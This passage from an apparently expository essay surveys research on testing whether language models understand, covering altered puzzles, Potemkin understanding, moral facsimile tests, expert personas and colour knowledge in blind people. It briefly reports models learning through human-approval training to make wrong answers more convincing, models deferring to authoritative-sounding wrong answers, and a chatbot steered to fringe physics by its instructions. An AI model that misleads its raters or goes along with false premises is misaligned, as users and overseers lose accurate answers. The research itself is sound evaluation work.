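The mistake is easy to understand in a system that learned to continue text, because almost every word in Anand's first question matches a problem that thousands of writers have discussed in the same way. The word "dead" has to outweigh all the others. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. They answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Training may also encourage models to ignore small changes, since a user who misstates a famous puzzle usually wants the famous answer.

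Collins and Thorne say that overshadowing could also describe the answers to the apocalypse puzzle. Telling the same story without the game show could help separate this explanation from the other one, that too little has been written about such situations. Suppose a hungry survivor has to choose among three boxes, two with goats and one with a car, and someone who knows the contents opens one of the others. If models then considered what the survivor needed, the fame of the original puzzle would have caused their earlier failure. If they still assumed that the survivor wanted the car, the lack of writing would be the better explanation.

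The table brings together the altered versions so far.

| Original | Change | Answer that fits the change | What models answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Hall | The doors are glass | Choose the box with the car | ChatGPT said to change in 2023, and later answered correctly |
| Monty Hall | The goats defecate on their way in | Use the droppings as a clue | ChatGPT answered correctly |
| Monty Hall | The players have survived an apocalypse | It depends on whether they want the car or a goat | All 20 models said to change to box B |
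| Schrödinger's cat | The cat is already dead | 0% | GPT-4o said 50% |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | There is only a goat | Row across once | GPT-4o gave several crossings |

### What could count against the explanation from text

Collins and Thorne expected models to handle the apocalypse puzzle differently within a year or two because their own paper would put the solution into print, or sooner if developers added it by hand. A simple retest therefore cannot test their view, which would explain a current model's success or failure by whether it had absorbed the new text.

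Part of their position is too cautious to refute. They grant that improvements in the design, size and training of models can raise performance, and say only that some apparent improvements depend mainly on what people have written. But they also conclude that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question that people have not written about. A researcher could test this claim with a large set of altered problems that have clear answers. The problems would need to be written after the models' training had ended and kept private, and the models would need to be prevented from searching the web. If models solved the problems about as often as people did, the claim would be false.

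Another approach would compare two models that learned from the same text but received different further training. If the model with more training on tasks with checkable answers solved altered puzzles that the other failed, a difference in the text they learned from could not explain the result.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) comes closest to a retest on newer models. It compares famous probability puzzles with modified versions, most of which disguise the puzzle by changing the story but keeping the probabilities. The models were almost perfect on the famous versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group can reverse in the combined data. Their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the modified versions.

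This drop in scores shows that recognising a puzzle had been helping the models. But they still solved most of the disguised puzzles, which would be surprising if they could only repeat familiar solutions. Some of the stronger models recognised the original through the disguise, so they may have retrieved part of the solution. People who know the answer to a famous puzzle would probably also do worse when they failed to recognise it, so we would need to know how far people's scores fall before treating a drop of this size as peculiar to machines.

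The study also included a Monty Hall puzzle altered so that the contestant should not switch boxes. Several models, but not all, still recommended switching. This version has a single correct answer, so it is stronger evidence of overshadowing in recent models than the apocalypse puzzle is in older ones. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, so the difference between models is hard to explain by the available text alone.

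*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026) presents the problems from the same research project, with those from well-known sources reworded so that models would not recognise them. Publication lets other researchers use the problems, but developers can also collect them to train the next models, and this kind of test becomes less informative as its problems become better known.

### Physics prompts with hidden mistakes

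To test a model on more than familiar text, an evaluator can change a puzzle or write a question that depends on working knowledge of a field. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes two questions about gravitational waves that Collins wrote to test such knowledge.

One question was whether LIGO-type detectors could detect a symmetrical "breathing" wave. These detectors compare the lengths of two arms at right angles. An ordinary gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in the other, which changes the difference between the arms. A breathing wave expands and contracts space equally in both directions, so if it arrives from directly overhead, the difference between two equal arms stays the same. Most of the models gave bland descriptions of how the detectors work. Some answered that the detectors could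 not detect the wave, and others made suggestions that Collins and colleagues call bizarre. As Collins and colleagues explain, the models failed to consider that nobody can turn a detector with arms kilometres long, or know in advance when a wave will arrive or where it will come from.

In the other prompt, the model was told that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and was asked to write up the discovery for a physics journal. This discovery is impossible for two reasons. A neutron star cannot have more than about 2.5 solar masses, which only one or two of the models pointed out. LIGO also could not detect such a heavy pair, which none of them noticed.

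As two objects spiral together, the frequency of their waves rises until they merge. Heavier pairs merge at lower frequencies. For a total mass M, the frequency at the last stable orbit is roughly

f ≈ c³ / (6√6 π G M) ≈ 4,400 Hz × (mass of the Sun / M)

where c is the speed of light and G is the gravitational constant. With M equal to 1,010 solar masses, f is about 4.4 Hz, and LIGO is of little use below about 10 Hz. Collins and colleagues add that such a low-frequency signal would not be in the template bank, the set of calculated waveforms that analysts match against the data to estimate the masses.

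The prompt tests both whether a model knows the physics and whether it will object. The user asked for an article and presented the detection as a fact, and a model that tends to go along with the user may write the article without checking. An examiner could ask another copy of the model whether LIGO can detect a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. A correct answer of no would suggest that the model had the knowledge but didn't use it when writing the article, while a yes would suggest that it lacked the knowledge. Collins and colleagues do not report such a check. They describe the two prompts only briefly, without scores or a comparison with physicists who received the same request.

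Models can do better when the question is direct. In the same paper, two experts marked ChatGPT 5.1 on five questions about proposed explanations of the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The model correctly found no basis for linking the constant to the golden ratio or to the best way of packing spheres. The experts gave it average marks of 7.0 and 8.6 out of 10.

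Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the models' failures on the two gravitational-wave prompts were not very surprising, because the prompts took considerable expertise to write and fell outside mainstream discussion. Collins's questions also suggest that someone who has interactional expertise but cannot do the research can find gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Defining a concept and using it

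An examiner can also keep the subject the same and ask for a different kind of answer. Anyone who can explain what a haiku is should be able to recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models.

They start from a theory of why exams work on people. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f assigns 1 to every string that it treats as valid and 0 to the rest, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only a few well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a *keystone*.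 If F is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, a keystone S is a smallest set of questions for which

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept. But a language model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, and so answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages with fake fronts that Potemkin is said to have built. A high exam score is therefore evidence that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

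To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used a definition as the keystone. Seven models each defined 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases). They got 211 of the 224 definitions right (94.2%). Each model then had to use the concepts by deciding whether an example was genuine, writing an example that met extra conditions, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

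One of their examples concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to write text that followed it, it produced words that did not rhyme. It then recognised that they did not rhyme. A person who understood the explanation would be unlikely to give this combination of answers.

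The *Potemkin rate* measures how often a model misapplies a concept that it has defined correctly. For writing and editing tasks, it is the share of wrong answers. When a model must decide whether an example is genuine, guessing would be right half the time, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the share of wrong answers, which gives guessing a rate of 1. The next table converts the doubled rates back to shares of wrong answers.

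| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Fewest wrong answers | Most wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% | DeepSeek-R1, about 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

Classification has the highest Potemkin rate, 0.55, but the smallest share of wrong answers. Models classified almost three quarters of the examples correctly, so 0.55 is not the share they misclassified.

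Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and they print examples to support this. But they did not give the same tasks to a group of people, so their human standard is an assumption, and Buckner's warning about inflated ideas of human competence applies. Many people can explain that a Shakespearean sonnet has fourteen lines in iambic pentameter but could not write one.

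Some of the tasks also tested more than the concept. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A model that had defined this concept might then have to construct a game with nine outcomes, exactly a given number of them Pareto optimal, without using any number twice. It could understand the concept and still make a mistake in the construction. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory, but only about 18% of those on psychological biases. Each figure comes from at most 11 answers, so the differences between subjects and models are uncertain.

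The test on psychological biases has a different problem, which is that some disagreement about the answers is normal. Models had to decide whether Reddit posts displayed biases such as naive cynicism, the belief that other people are more selfish than they are. The correct answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists, and models disagreed with it 31% to 41% of the time. To tell how much of that disagreement came from misunderstanding, we would need to know how often another psychologist disagreed with the same verdicts.

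Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone. A teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understood it. They therefore required models to classify several examples correctly as well, and then checked whether they could answer ten more questions. The longer keystone improved the results only modestly. Their standard was strict, however, because a model had to get all ten right. One that was right 95% of the time on each question would manage this in only

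0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of attempts, if its mistakes were independent.

### Whether models disagree with themselves

A model can misuse a concept because it has a wrong but consistent idea of it, or because its answers conflict. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, and later asked each model to classify its own answers as examples or non-examples. They doubled the rate at which the classifications disagreed with the original answers, so a score of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 is the score expected from guessing.

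GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, which means they contradicted themselves about 30% of the time. The average score was 0.22, which corresponds to 11% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04 and o3-mini scored 0.03. Developers trained both to work through a problem at length before answering, which may have helped, though Gemini 2.0 also scored only 0.09.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts as well as mistaken ones. This fits GPT-4o but not every model. Qwen2-VL was fairly consistent, with a score of 0.13, yet had the highest Potemkin rate in two tasks and tied for the highest in the third. Claude 3.5 often contradicted itself but made the fewest mistakes in writing and editing. An examiner therefore cannot use a model's consistency as a substitute for checking its answers.

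They also ran a test that needed no human marking. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard benchmark, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then mark the answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, in which one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

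The test also included answers in which the model had deliberately made a subtle mistake, to catch a marker that approved everything. The average Potemkin rate was 0.62, again after doubling, so the verdicts were wrong in 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate a lower bound, because a model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it escapes detection. The deliberate mistakes weaken this argument, because if a model tries to spoil an answer but accidentally leaves it correct, the test counts its later approval as a failure even though the approval was right.

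The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the rates are poor estimates of what current models do. The method is still useful because an examiner can repeat it with new concepts and give the same tasks to people.

### Moral questions and the facsimile problem

The same difficulty arises in ethics, where a model's training text includes enormous numbers of dilemmas and opinions about them. In a February 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguished moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. An account by Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, appears in UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham.

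*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem* as the difficulty of knowing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because the training data also contains reasons.

One remedy is an adversarial test, designed to expose imitation with a case the model is unlikely to have seen. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an example in which a man donates sperm so that his son and the son's partner can have a child. The son would be the child's father in daily life and its half-brother genetically. The case resembles incest but has different ethical implications, and a model that rejects it only because of the resemblance is probably matching patterns. Someone could object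 for other reasons, such as pressure within the family, so an examiner has to check the model's reason as well as its verdict. The example has also been published, so future models will be able to learn what to say about it.

Haas and colleagues also propose confirmatory tests, in which success would be positive evidence of competence. An examiner could change details of a case and see whether the model responds only to those that matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people would excuse it if the lie protected a surprise party. Whether the lie was told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The examiner could also ask a model to reason under the principles of biomedical ethics in one case and under military rules of engagement in another. A model that adjusted its reasoning appropriately would have shown that it can do more than repeat standard verdicts, though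 an actor with no moral commitments could do the same.

Tests also have to vary how a question is asked. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave substantially different, and even opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. At most one of two opposite answers can express a settled view, and the examiner cannot tell from the contradiction which one does, or whether the model has a settled view at all.

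Most existing tests could not detect imitation of this kind. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. All but one of the 69 required verdicts, but only 33 required justifications and 28 checked whether judgements were consistent. Almost all the cases came with the morally relevant facts already picked out. Only one paper required the model to find them in a raw stream of information, as people usually have to. The survey does not cover papers after mid-2025.

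*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests a model by having it list the morally relevant features of a case before and after a change that should not matter morally. A program compares the two lists, so no person or other model has to decide which features are correct. However, a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would still appear stable. Like the Potemkin study's check for self-contradiction, the test can show that a model lacks competence but not that it has it.

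A comparison with people gives better evidence that wording matters. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, which suggests that the earlier agreement depended partly on familiar text. The size of the effect varied between models, so one model's result may not apply to the others.

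Low scores can mislead as well. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a case and lay out the steps. The models scored poorly, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the problem came from the required output format and the way the task was framed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) likewise re-examines recent pessimistic findings, including those from a benchmark of 1,000 cases with human-written marking guides. An examiner who changes both the problem and the format cannot tell which change caused a failure.

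May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he allows that future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It recommends that doubters put any moral problem they like to one of the best models, with its reasoning mode on. A sceptic may learn a good deal by inventing a new problem and pressing the model on details. Asking about a favourite philosophical dilemma will probably produce an excellent answer, but the model could be drawing on the many that philosophers have already written.

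## Expert personas, persuasive answers and the people who judge them

Pressing a model on the details of a moral problem is useful only if the questioner can tell a good reply from a bad one. Many users try to get better replies by giving the model an *expert persona*, an instruction such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The instruction doesn't change the network, so it cannot add medical knowledge. It might help the model use knowledge it already has, or only make the answer sound more like a cardiologist's.

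### Whether an expert persona makes answers more accurate

Basil and colleagues concluded in *Playing Pretend* (2025) that expert personas do not improve factual accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups that study with other evaluations in which the effects on accuracy were small and hard to predict.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, got slightly more favourable results with nine open-weight models on 27 sets of factual, reasoning and mathematics questions, all with answers that a program could check. Depending on the model and the kind of persona, accuracy rose or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the sets. Llama-3.1-70B did particularly well with personas such as "expert in ancient history", improving on 37% of the sets and getting worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, given narrower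 personas such as "expert in Minoan civilization", got worse on 22% of the sets and improved on 11%.

The researchers had a language model write these personas after reading each question, so an instruction to be an expert in Minoan civilisation also reveals the question's topic, which could account for some of the benefit. Hand-written personas, which named only the subject of a whole set of questions, had no significant effect overall. On many sets, the model scored about the same whether it was told to be an expert in the subject, a neighbouring subject or an unrelated one.

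Irrelevant details could hurt performance more than expertise helped it. Telling a model its name or favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so chance would produce some small drops, but not one that large.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B had to give the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36. The model got this right without a persona, but with a mathematics expert persona it counted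 nine outcomes below 3.

The same kind of persona raised scores on some other tasks, with gains of 0.60 points out of 10 on science and engineering questions and 0.65 on extracting information from a text. Another language model assigned these scores, and Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the scoring model, rather than to new factual knowledge. In models trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, almost any persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise matched the task, so a longer prompt seems to have been enough to raise them.

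The difference between the two studies may come from their prompts. Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly used a single sentence, while Hu and colleagues also used long descriptions, which did more damage. Neither study gives an examiner reason to expect a model to know more because someone has called it an expert.

### What expert personas do change

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for a persona to affect how a model writes. Ji and colleagues therefore used real requests in which a user had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. A simulated user continued each conversation for three to five turns. A language model graded most aspects of the answers against checklists, while a program checked explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase.

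The table gives the change in percentage points when the model had a persona. "Expert depth" means signs of expert reasoning, such as setting priorities and noticing exceptions.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +6.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +6.6 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +8.0 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
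| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

The effect of personas on correctness depends on which model marks the answers. The correctness column appears to show a benefit, but those marks came from Qwen3.5-397B. When Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models mark 200 of the pairs again, the direction of the effect varied by marker. The gain in expert depth remained with the other markers and after adjusting for answer length. There is therefore good evidence that personas make many models' answers look deeper, but no firm evidence that the answers are more correct.

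Some of the added depth was useful. One user asked for a framework and Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic prediction method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. An examiner who saw only the answer without a persona would have underestimated what the model could say about the problem.

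More detail also leaves more room for unsupported claims. About a third of one model's failures of this kind involved unsupported statistics, and a quarter involved named people, organisations or similar details. The overall effect was small, at most 2.5 percentage points, and it disappeared after the adjustment for length. Ji and colleagues did not check whether the unsupported claims were false.

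The clearest decline was in following instructions, where scores fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. A program checked the answers, so no marker's taste could have affected this result. The decline matters most for evaluations that require a fixed answer format.

A smaller experiment shows how an average can hide such changes. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark the answers out of 5. With a persona chosen to fit the question, expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy (4.05 to 4.01) and the average of all six measures (4.39 to 4.38) hardly changed. Personas slightly improved answers to requests for advice and worsened answers to requests for an explanation. Xiao and colleagues used only one answering model and one marker, but their result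 agrees with the larger study on the main point, that a reader who takes technical depth as a sign of accuracy will overrate answers given with a persona.

### Whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that small models trained on a stronger model's answers picked up that model's style more than its accuracy. Wen and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing.

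If the people who score answers overlook some mistakes, a model can earn approval either by being right or by being wrong in ways they do not notice. Training strengthens both behaviors, even if no one intends the second. Training on tasks that a program can check avoids this problem to the extent that the check is sound.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well ordinary readers judge whether a model's answer is right. They asked a model a question and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer as a measure of its confidence. They then had the model write an explanation for that answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

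The researchers scored both kinds of confidence with a measure called the *AUC*:

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong answer)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Type of question | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
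| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short answer | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the same scale, the blind judges in the street-crossing experiment would have scored about 0.75 against sighted pretenders. The tasks are very different, but unlike most of these readers, the blind judges knew the subject from experience.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. Readers trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

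Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In these cases readers separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the models' usual explanations. The improvement came from information about the model's confidence, which the usual explanations had left out. Readers had learned nothing more about physics or law, and their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

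The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were wrong far more often than a typical user would find today. All three models are also old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that alone would not help a reader notice the remaining ones. When readers overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

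### Ratings of moral advice

Moral advice is harder to score because there is seldom an agreed answer, so researchers have often relied on ratings. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's more highly, including for intelligence and trustworthiness. The human evaluations came from university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to style.

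In 2025 Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Lay readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. However, some of the columns may have been in the model's training text.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by choosing 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example, to make the styles similar. Their readers were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 17 of whom responded.

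On a 7-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.48. Other readers, asked to choose the more useful of the two pieces of advice, chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall. The figure was 60% among people recruited online, 51% among business students and 56% among the experts.

The expert figure comes from only 11 people. Its confidence interval, converted from odds to percentages, runs from about 34% to 75%, so the experts as a group could have preferred either adviser by a wide margin. The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4's advice was obviously poor to people who knew the subject, but they may still have found faults in it. They were asked which advice was more useful, and useful advice can contain a weak argument.

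Readers' preferences also depended on what they knew about the source. In a further experiment with 642 people, 27% said before seeing any advice that they would rather have it from an AI than from a human expert. Among those who then read both pieces, 47% preferred the AI's when the pieces were labelled and 54% when they were not. Meincke and colleagues kept the advice the same, so an examiner who wants ratings of the advice should remove the labels.

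Some faults can't be seen in a single piece of advice. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models showed a stronger *omission bias* (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. The models were also systematically biased toward answering "yes" or "no", which people were not. One of the researchers, Maier, warned that advice can look compelling without being sound. A reader could find each reply thoughtful without discovering that rewording the question would have reversed it.

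Even perfect agreement with human opinion would not show whether a model is competent. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

### A chatbot steered towards fringe physics

Collins and colleagues separated fluency from accuracy more sharply. Two physicists selected ten papers on each of two subjects, the fine structure constant and gravitational waves, from viXra, an online archive of alternative views. The team loaded each set into a customised version of ChatGPT, without retraining the model, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. Selecting the papers took about ten hours per subject, and the remaining setup took a few more.

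The physicists then marked the answers to 11 basic questions. The ordinary chatbot mostly scored between 7 and 10 out of 10, and the customised versions scored 2 or less. When asked whether LIGO had detected gravitational waves, a customised version answered yes, but described them as waves in a field or in the vacuum, with no curvature of spacetime. A reader would need to know some physics to see the error.

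The physicists had chosen the fringe papers and written the questions, so they were not neutral markers. But the gap is too large, and the mistakes too basic, for this to matter much. The claim that the answers would persuade the public has weaker support, because Collins and colleagues tested no lay readers. They saw no reason to think that non-specialists would notice the difference, and said that the non-physicists on their own team could not have done so without help. A test could give lay readers answers from both versions in random order and ask them to pick out the mainstream ones.

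The low marks are also weak evidence about the underlying model's knowledge of physics, since the same model answered well without the fringe papers. They measure how it behaves under one set of instructions. An examiner who receives a chatbot from someone else needs to know what documents and instructions came with it, because the examiner can't detect their effect from the quality of its prose.

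### Which judges can mark for competence

Language models can mark thousands of answers at low cost. In the study of personas by Ji and colleagues, three people marked 100 pairs of answers using the same checklists as the main model judge. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model's agreement with each person was between 0.60 and 0.70, about the same as the people's agreement with each other, 0.62. A model can therefore replace an ordinary marker for checklist items that both can assess, but the conflicting marks for correctness show that it cannot do so for every kind of judgement.

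Confident claims can also sway models. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a model on multiple-choice questions with and without a note supporting a wrong answer. The model's error rate was 0.9% without a note and 6.6% when another participant tentatively suggested the wrong answer after the options. The rate rose to 49.9% when the session's organiser stated the wrong answer firmly in the same place, and to 90.0% when the organiser's note came before the question and included a false reason.

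Changing the authority from the organiser to a professor of the subject made a difference of less than two points. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), by contrast, compared a wider range of people, such as medical students and board-certified physicians, and found that models moved further towards the endorsed answer as the endorser's rank rose, even when the answer was wrong. Models trained to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

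In both experiments the models were answering questions, so the evidence about marking is indirect. Still, a model is in a similar position when it marks an answer that begins "As a cardiologist with twenty years of experience". An examiner should remove such claims before marking, although the confident tone and technical vocabulary will remain.

Specialists are the best judges of whether an explanation is correct when no program can check it, but only within their own specialty. One physicist who marked Collins's answers about gravitational waves came from a department where the subject was not central, and gave almost random marks. Where specialists disagree, as in ethics, they can still point out a factual mistake or a missing consideration, but their overall preference is weak evidence of competence.

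Lay readers can judge whether an explanation is clear to them and whether they would act on the advice. They, rather than specialists, should judge how persuasive a chatbot is to the public. Their ratings should not be used to measure correctness on subjects they do not know.

An examiner can test any judge in advance with answers whose correctness is known. These should include wrong answers in polished prose and right answers in clumsy prose, so that the judge cannot rely on style. The AUC of the judge's marks measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones.

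## What language alone teaches about colour, sound and touch

Blind players in Collins and Evans's imitation games talked convincingly about seeing, but the games did not show what they knew about it. Psychologists have tested such knowledge more directly with colour, which nobody can touch or hear. People born blind learn about colour mainly from what others say, so their answers indicate how much a person can learn about it from talk without seeing it. Language models can take many of the same tests.

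### What people born blind know about colour

In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University compared 20 adults blind from birth with 19 sighted adults. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes their three experiments. In the first, participants named a common colour for everyday objects and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour.

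The groups differed most on the names. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with practically all of the sighted ones. Kim and colleagues measured agreement within each group by

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of answers for an object and nᵢ is the number that used a particular colour word. D is the probability that two members of the group, picked at random, gave the same word. If ten of 20 people say "yellow" and the other ten all name different colours, D is (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or about 0.24. If everyone says "yellow", D is 1. Blind participants agreed with each other much less than sighted participants did, for natural and manufactured objects alike.

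Blind and sighted people differed much less on how colour works. Both groups expected two strawberries to be the same colour, and also two stop signs, whose colour serves a purpose. They thought two books were less likely to match. A blind person might infer from the similar feel and taste of strawberries that they share a colour, but touch gives no such clue about the colour of stop signs.

The second experiment used invented objects, so participants could not answer from memory. They imagined finding an unknown civilisation on a remote island, with objects such as green gems used for power, and judged whether the next object of the same kind would have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants gave very similar answers. In the experiment with real objects, blind participants had distinguished natural things from ordinary manufactured ones slightly less sharply than sighted participants.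 Kim and colleagues detected no such difference with the invented objects, although they could easily have missed a small one with only 39 participants.

Finally, participants explained why objects have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed the colours of objects like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, contrasts these results with an intuition, dating back to John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would miss any deeper understanding. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), she concludes that talking to people conveys an understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts. One likely reason is that people seldom mention what everyone can see, so a speaker has more reason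 to point out that a banana is green than that it is yellow.

Language also passes on some less obvious associations. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) report in *Learning about color from language* that many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

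A person can know a fact about colour and still not use it unprompted. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when they grouped the same foods.

### Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 on the same task

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job (a book of fairy tales, for example) but not the other (an instruction manual).

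The researchers compared the answers with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two raters place the objects. Without ties, it is

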